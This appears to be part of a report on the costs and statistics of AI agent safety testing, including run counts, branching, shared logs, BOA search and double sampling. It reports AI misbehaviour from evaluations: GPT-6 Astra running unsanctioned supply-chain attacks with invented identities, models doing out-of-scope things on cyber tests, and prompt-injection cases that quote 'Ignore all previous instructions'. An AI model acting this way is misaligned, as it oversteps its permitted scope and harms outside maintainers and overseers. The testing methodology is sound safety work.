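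Suppose half the states lead to harm 20% of the time and the other half never do. Then *B* is 0.01 and *W* is 0.08. Running 20 continuations from each of ten states costs $69 and gives a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.7 percentage points. Spending the same amount on 61 separate runs gives a standard error of 3.8 points, so branching barely improves the estimate of the overall rate in this case.

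Branching is much more useful for studying what happens after a rare event. If one run in 20 reaches a dangerous situation by step 40, a tester needs about 400 runs, costing about $450, to see it 20 times. With branching, the tester needs about 20 runs to reach the situation once and another $6 to continue from it 20 times, about $29 in total. All 20 continuations share one route into the situation, so it is better to branch from several routes. Lin, Suri and colleagues used a similar idea in their search for unsafe trajectories.

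Saving the environment may be the hard part of branching. *LITMUS* (2026), a safety benchmark that gives agents a real operating system, can roll the whole system back to an earlier state. It uses rollback to make tests repeatable, and branching needs the same ability. The paper argues that another benchmark, ClawSafety, cannot give reproducible results partly because it lacks rollback. Rollback cannot undo anything that has left the machine, such as an email to a real person.

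#### Sharing the logs

Other researchers can reuse a run only if they can get the full record and understand it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for these records. Each record shows who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual test items, and for agents it can include every message, every tool call and the sandbox logs. Conversion programs translate results from widely used testing software, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI, into this format.

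By May 2026, the project's public store held more than 200,000 results from 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent runs.

Many of these results would be of little use to a safety tester. The file with the individual items is optional, and a tester can't turn a summary score into a prefix or apply a new judge to it. Settings are often missing too. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Gaps like this can make a comparison meaningless. For example, LLaMA 65B has reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the testing software.

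Using every expensive run twice would halve the cost. Hugging Face's article credits Ndzomga's filter alone with reducing it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, so its figures do not support its claim that reuse would save more than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. The stronger argument for sharing runs is that a second team gets them complete, including any rare failures. But public logs can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do better on those tasks than on new ones.

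#### Why stored runs age

An old run shows how an old agent behaved. A newer model may search the inbox in a different order, never make the mistake that led to the dangerous step, or try something no earlier agent could do. Tests that reuse old prefixes then cover situations that no longer arise and miss the new ones. Williams and colleagues found fairly little error of this kind with ChatGPT conversations, but agents' histories can vary more between models than conversations do.

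Tasks chosen by a filter also become outdated. Over three and a half months of new entries on Terminal-Bench, Ndzomga found that the selected tasks gradually became less suitable, and warns that a sudden jump in ability can make them outdated faster. Fixing this takes another round of full runs. To check stored prefixes, a tester can run the new model live on just a few tasks, cut prefixes from those runs, and compare the model's unsafe rates on the new and old prefixes.

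### What each method preserves

The savings in the table do not simply multiply when methods are combined. For example, Ndzomga's filter keeps tasks of middling difficulty, whose outcomes are probably the hardest to predict, so EarlyEval may stop fewer runs on a suite that has already been filtered.

| Method | Saving | Order of models | Overall rate | Rare events | Evidence from safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
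| Flash-HELM and tinyBenchmarks | 100 to 200 times, on single calls | Nearly the same with Flash-HELM | Within about 2 points with tinyBenchmarks | Not measured | None; mainly capability tests |
| Ndzomga's filter | 44–70% of tasks | Largely the same | Poorly preserved | Mostly removed | None; capability tests only |
| EarlyEval | 13–26% of steps | Nearly the same | Success rate within about 2 points | Missed if they come after the halt | None; capability tests only |
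| Tools played by a model | 15 minutes instead of 8 hours in ToolEmu | Not shown | Uncertain, as 31% of reported failures were unrealistic | Testers can create them but not learn their frequency | ToolEmu |
| Tools simulated in code | Not measured | Not shown | Not shown | Testers can create them but not learn their frequency | Simulated safety tests exist, but *MCP-Persona*'s fidelity check comes from a capability test |
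| Prefixes from stored runs | $0.56 to $0.14 in the worked example | Uncertain | Only for the chosen step | Preserved if an earlier run contains them | Anthropic's reruns of real incidents |
| Branching from a saved state | 69% in the worked example | Not shown | Little gain over separate runs | Good for studying what follows a known event | Search by Lin and colleagues, with no measured saving |
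| Shared logs | The full cost of a repeated run | Unchanged for models already tested | Unchanged for models already tested | Preserved if the full record is public | Reuse of OpenAgentSafety runs to test guard models |

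## How many runs a comparison needs, and how to divide a budget

The price of a run matters because a comparison can need more than a thousand runs. Suppose one payment assistant pays the fraudster in 20% of runs and another pays in 25%. If a tester runs each assistant 50 times, the safer one will look worse about a quarter of the time by chance.

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how often the tester is willing to be wrong. A common standard is 5% significance with 80% power. A 5% significance level means that two equally safe models appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. With 80% power, a real difference of the expected size shows up in four comparisons out of five.

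Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true unsafe rates, and let *n* be the number of independent runs of each model. A measured rate has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. To meet the standard, the true difference must be 2.80 times its standard error, where 2.80 is 1.96 (for the significance level) plus 0.84 (for the power). Squaring and solving for *n* gives

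*n* = 7.84·[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For 20% and 25%, *n* is about 1,090. The table shows the cost per model at the cached prices of the worked example.

| Unsafe rates | Runs per model | Single calls | 10-step runs | 50-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% and 29.2% | 40 | $1 | $6 | $45 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | $7 | $45 | $328 |
| 7.8% and 12.6% | 620 | $14 | $95 | $701 |
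| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | $25 | $168 | $1,230 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,310 | $52 | $356 | $2,610 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it. The third row uses real rates from AISI, which counted how often models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests by doing something prohibited or out of scope. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A tester who expected a gap of that size would need about 620 runs of each model.

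Published comparisons of long tasks often use far fewer runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. If those were the true rates, telling the two models apart would take 290 attempts per model.

Testers need fewer runs if they give both models the same scenarios, because a scenario that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Using the same scenarios subtracts 2*c*·√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] from the expression in square brackets, where *c* is the correlation between the two models' results on the same scenario. If *c* is 0.5, the number of runs needed falls from 1,090 to about 550.

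### A gap that 40 runs can show

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets when its only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

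Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which here means getting malicious code into an outside software project, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a typical attack, Astra wrote the malicious code and invented identities to submit it for human review (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as permission.

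The formula gives 40 runs per model for a gap this wide. Sol would complete only two or three attacks in 40 runs, too few for the formula to be accurate. A standard correction for small samples raises the number to about 48. At the price of the cached 50-step run, 48 runs cost $54 per model, or about $120 if a simulator at the same prices produces the tools' outputs.

AISI then told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behavior, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If the runs are independent, the drop is much too large to be chance. But the result covers only ten scenarios, each run about five times with each version of the instructions. And if AISI chose the scenarios using the same 50 runs, some of the drop would have happened without the new instructions, because scenarios picked for a high count tend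 to have a lower one when rerun.

The main limitation AISI names is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). More runs in the same simulation would not remove this limitation.

The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the number of runs. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for describing Astra as far better behaved than Sol while omitting the independent findings.

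### When a test finds no failures

GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's simulations, but AISI ran it on a smaller set of tests. Zero completed attacks is weaker evidence that a model rarely attacks when there are fewer runs.

If the true unsafe rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest unsafe rate compatible with *n* safe runs is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 50 safe runs with no unsafe ones are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 6%, close to the 6.3% that AISI measured for Sol. A tester with only that result could not claim the model was safer than Sol.

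Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. In the worked example, that costs $68 for single calls, $460 for 10-step runs and $3,390 for 50-step runs. One unsafe run raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4,700 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

A safe model can also fail this test by bad luck. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, 3,000 runs will still include at least one failure about 26% of the time. Testers should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to a failure. If they start again and report only the clean attempt, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

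The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation tested. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A payment assistant with 3,000 clean runs on poisoned invoices might still obey a poisoned calendar entry.

### Repeating a task or adding new ones

Both formulas count independent runs, and repeats of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If the payment assistant ignores a clumsy fake invoice 1,000 times, the tester can be fairly confident that it will ignore that invoice again, but still knows almost nothing about how it would handle a more convincing one.

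The variance formula for branched runs, *B*/*m* + *W*/(*m*·*k*), also applies here, where *m* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of runs of each task, *B* is the variance in the true unsafe rate between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose the overall unsafe rate is 20%, and *B* and *W* are both 0.08. Running 50 tasks once each gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Running each task eight times costs eight times as much and only reduces the error to 4.2 points. Running 400 different tasks once each reduces it to 2.0 points for the same model fees as the eight repeated runs, but requires writing 350 more tasks.

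Running each HAL task eight times, a design that Hugging Face calls statistically credible, would raise the bill from $40,000 to an estimated $320,000. The repeats would show how consistent the agents are on HAL's tasks. They would show much less about how agents perform on other tasks, because several of the benchmarks have only about 50 tasks each.

Repeated runs can still show whether an agent is more reliable on some tasks than on others, which an average success rate doesn't show. Hugging Face cites an agent on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, the agent would have passed all eight runs on fewer than 2% of tasks, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

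The same distinction matters for safety. An agent with an unsafe rate of 5% might fail every time on one task in 20, or it might have a 5% chance of failing on any task. In the first case, the company can find those tasks and block them. In the second, no task is safe to leave unsupervised, because each has a 34% chance of producing at least one unsafe act within eight runs.

Even separate runs may not be independent. During the 122 runs that AISI carried out on two simulated networks in July 2026, some agents used accounts and notes that an earlier agent had left on the internet. Before each run, testers need to reset everything the agent can change. When they compare rates, they should also count unsafe runs rather than individual unsafe actions, because the 19 unsanctioned actions in that exercise came from only ten runs.

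### Searching for unsafe runs

Repeated runs are an inefficient way to find rare behavior. If the payment assistant has a 1% chance of paying the fraudster on a particular invoice, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Lin and colleagues argue that testers should search for rare trajectories instead of waiting for them to occur. Their system, BOA (2026), searches using the model's own probabilities.

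A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Many tests use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token and so produces only one trajectory per task. BOA explores a tree of alternatives, extending the text four tokens at a time, considering up to ten continuations at each point, and running each tool call it reaches. It explores widely early in a response and later concentrates on the branches that look most likely to become unsafe.

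The tree is far too large to explore completely, so the tester sets a *likelihood budget*, *ε*. BOA considers a trajectory only if its probability is at least *ε* times that of a typical trajectory of the same length. The comparison has to take account of length because every extra token makes a trajectory less probable, and any fixed cutoff would exclude all the long ones. The result is

safety score = total probability of the safe trajectories within the budget / total probability of all trajectories within the budget

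Suppose three trajectories fall within the budget, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the agent pays the fraudster only in the last one. The safety score is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. A greedy run would probably have followed one of the safe trajectories and shown no problem.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench. Qwen2.5-32B had an average safety score of 0.53 and Llama-3.1-70B had 0.52. On the prompts where all four models had been safe under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88, so the search found unsafe trajectories that the greedy runs missed. The averages are not unsafe rates for the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the prompts to give a mixture of greedy results.

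They also used BOA to compare defenses on seven prompt-injection cases. An instruction aimed specifically at injected text raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.40 to 0.83, while a general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. Removing the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" from the attacks made them more effective against all four models, possibly because the phrase triggers a refusal. Seven cases are too few for these results to be more than suggestive.

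Batching and reusing earlier verdicts kept the cost modest. On Nvidia H100 processors, the average search took 122 to 358 seconds per prompt, depending on the model, or 2.4 to 7.2 hours for all 72 prompts. If each search used one processor, this would cost $6 to $18 per model at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for an H100. Most models generated about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary samples would.

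BOA's advantage over repeated runs is less certain than the paper suggests. The main experiment compares it with one greedy run per prompt. A fairer comparison would give random sampling the same computing time. The paper describes the reported score as the fraction of explored trajectories that are safe. If that fraction is not weighted by probability, it will make models look less safe than they are, because the search targets unsafe branches. The search on Llama-3.1-70B generated only 1,100 tokens per prompt, which may be a few turns of text.

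BOA also requires token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their closed models. It is most useful for finding examples of unsafe behavior on a task the tester already has, but it does not reduce the number of different tasks a tester needs.

### Using cheap items to correct a few live runs

A tester who has both a cheap and a live version of each scenario can combine them. The tester gives the model the cheap version of all *N* scenarios and runs a random *n* of them live as well. The live runs provide the estimate, and the cheap results correct for any bad luck in which scenarios were drawn:

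estimated unsafe rate = live rate on the *n* scenarios + *β*·(cheap rate on all *N* − cheap rate on the *n*)

Suppose the cheap test finds an unsafe rate of 12% across 1,000 scenarios but only 10% on the 100 that the tester also runs live, and the live runs have an unsafe rate of 20%. The 100 scenarios were apparently a little safer than average, so with *β* at 0.8 the estimate rises to 20% + 0.8 × (12% − 10%) = 21.6%.

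Statisticians call this *double sampling*, a method that Jerzy Neyman described for surveys in 1938. Control variates in computer simulation and prediction-powered inference in machine learning use closely related corrections. The cheap test can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the estimate uses only the difference between two rates from that test.

#### When it saves money

The saving depends on *ρ*, which here means the correlation between the cheap and live results across scenarios for one model. Let *σ*² be the variance of the live results. With the best choice of *β*, the cheap results account for a share *ρ*² of that variance and leave 1 − *ρ*² unexplained. The tester averages the explained part over all *N* scenarios and the unexplained part over only *n*, so the variance of the estimate is

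*σ*²·[*ρ*²/*N* + (1 − *ρ*²)/*n*]

Let *r* be the price of a cheap item divided by the price of a live run. A budget that would pay for *M* live runs has to satisfy *n* + *r*·*N* = *M*. The variance is lowest when *N*/*n* = *ρ*/√[*r*(1 − *ρ*²)], and it then equals

(*σ*²/*M*)·[√(1 − *ρ*²) + *ρ*√*r*]²

Spending everything on live runs would give a variance of *σ*²/*M*. The combination is therefore better only if the expression in square brackets is below 1, which works out to

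*ρ* > 2√*r*/(1 + *r*)

If a single call costs a fiftieth as much as a live run, combining the two saves money only when *ρ* exceeds 0.28. At *ρ* = 0.6, the combination gives the same precision as live runs alone for about 22% less money, using about five single calls for every live run. At *ρ* = 0.9, it saves 68%. Even if single calls were free, the saving could not exceed *ρ*², which is 36% at *ρ* = 0.6.

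The method is much less useful for short runs. A single call costs about a seventh as much as the cached 10-step run, which raises the minimum *ρ* to 0.67. A fixed prefix that stops just before step 30 costs a quarter as much as the cached 30-step run, so it needs a *ρ* of at least 0.80.

#### Which correlation counts

The rank correlation between two benchmarks cannot substitute for *ρ*. The +0.72 correlation between StrongREJECT and AgentHarm describes whether models that do well on one test also do well on the other. Double sampling depends on whether the scenarios a particular model fails in the cheap version are also the ones it fails live. Two tests could rank 20 models identically and still have a *ρ* of zero within every model, for example if each model were equally likely to fail on any scenario.

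A tester has to measure *ρ* by running perhaps 100 scenarios in both versions, and check it again for each new model. The saving may be small, because when every result is simply safe or unsafe, the two unsafe rates limit how high *ρ* can be. If the cheap version finds 40% unsafe and the live version 10%, *ρ* cannot exceed 0.41, and the saving is at most 6% even if a cheap run costs a fiftieth as much as a live one. Averaging several cheap calls for each scenario may raise *ρ* by removing some of the randomness.

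### Why models that pass a screen still need live runs

Single-call tests cannot reveal a failure that occurs only in live runs, no matter how many calls are made. Running only the models that look suspicious in single-call tests live would save money, but it could miss these failures. Flash-HELM similarly saves money by testing weak models on small samples, but its small samples come from the same test as the full ones, so a larger sample corrects the error.

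Suppose a company screens 100 versions of its assistant with a cheap test, and 20 of them would be unsafe in live runs. The test flags 12 of the unsafe versions and misses the other eight. It also flags eight safe versions. The company runs only the 20 flagged versions live and confirms that 12 are unsafe. Every unsafe version it knows about failed the cheap test, so the test appears to catch them all. The company may not find out about the eight missed versions until one of them causes harm.

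In BLINDSPOT, a one-turn screen would have passed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, although both acted unsafely in some full runs.

The remedy is to run a random sample of the passing versions live. If the company ran ten of the 80, it would have a 67% chance of including at least one of the eight unsafe ones. It should also keep sampling over time, because developers who repeatedly change a model until it passes the cheap test may fix what that test measures without changing the model's live behavior.

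### Three ways to spend $5,000

The plans below use the cached prices from the worked example and assume live runs of 50 steps unless stated otherwise. They cover only model fees, so environments and human reviewers cost extra.

| Purpose | Purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Checking ten new versions | 2,000 single calls and 400 live runs for each version | $4,970 |
| Choosing between two models | 1,090 live runs of each model for each of two risks | $4,930 |
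| Deciding on a release | 3,000 live runs and 135 runs of 150 steps, all with a model judge | $4,990 |

**Checking each new version.** The single calls cost $45 per version and can detect a rise in the unsafe rate from 20% to about 24%. They are good at catching changes that damage the model's response to a familiar attack. The 400 live runs cost $452 and can detect a rise from 20% to about 28%. The tester should do the live runs whether or not the version passes the single-call test. If nothing has changed, ten comparisons at 5% significance have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the tester should run a second test before rejecting a version.

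**Choosing between two models.** The money goes to live runs because single calls might rank the models in the wrong order. The plan can detect a difference between rates of 20% and 25% for two risks, such as planted instructions and excess authority. Both models should face the same scenarios. Few suites have 1,090 scenarios, and a tester who repeats scenarios to reach that number can be confident only about the ones in the suite. If *ρ* is 0.6 in a pilot, adding single calls would give the same precision for about $1,070 less.

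**Deciding on a release.** This plan is meant to rule out severe failures at rates above 1 in 1,000. In the first two plans, a program can check whether a particular unsafe act occurred. Before a release, the tester is looking for any serious harm, so a model judge reads every trajectory, which adds $660 to the $3,390 for the live runs. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures, a clean result rules out only rates above 1 in 800. The remaining $940 or so pays for 135 runs of 150 steps each, which may reveal problems that start after step 50. If all 135 are clean, the unsafe rate at that length could still be as high as 2.2%.

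A reduced task set that keeps only scenarios of medium difficulty would be a poor choice for the release test, because it leaves out most of the rare failures. Some runs should instead use scenarios based on past incidents, as AISI's tests of Astra did. AISI warns that testers must also look for failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent and open problem.

The release plan depends on runs that cost about a dollar, but some runs cost far more. AISI tested whether models could gain administrative control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network, on their own. For this test, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

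A dozen runs were enough to show that the two Astra models could solve the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above 78%, at least from the starting position in the test, which a setup error made easier than AISI intended. But at those prices, $5,000 would buy only about 29 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra or 11 of GPT-6 Astra. If a tester looked for unsafe acts in that many runs and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 10% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 24% for GPT-6 Astra.
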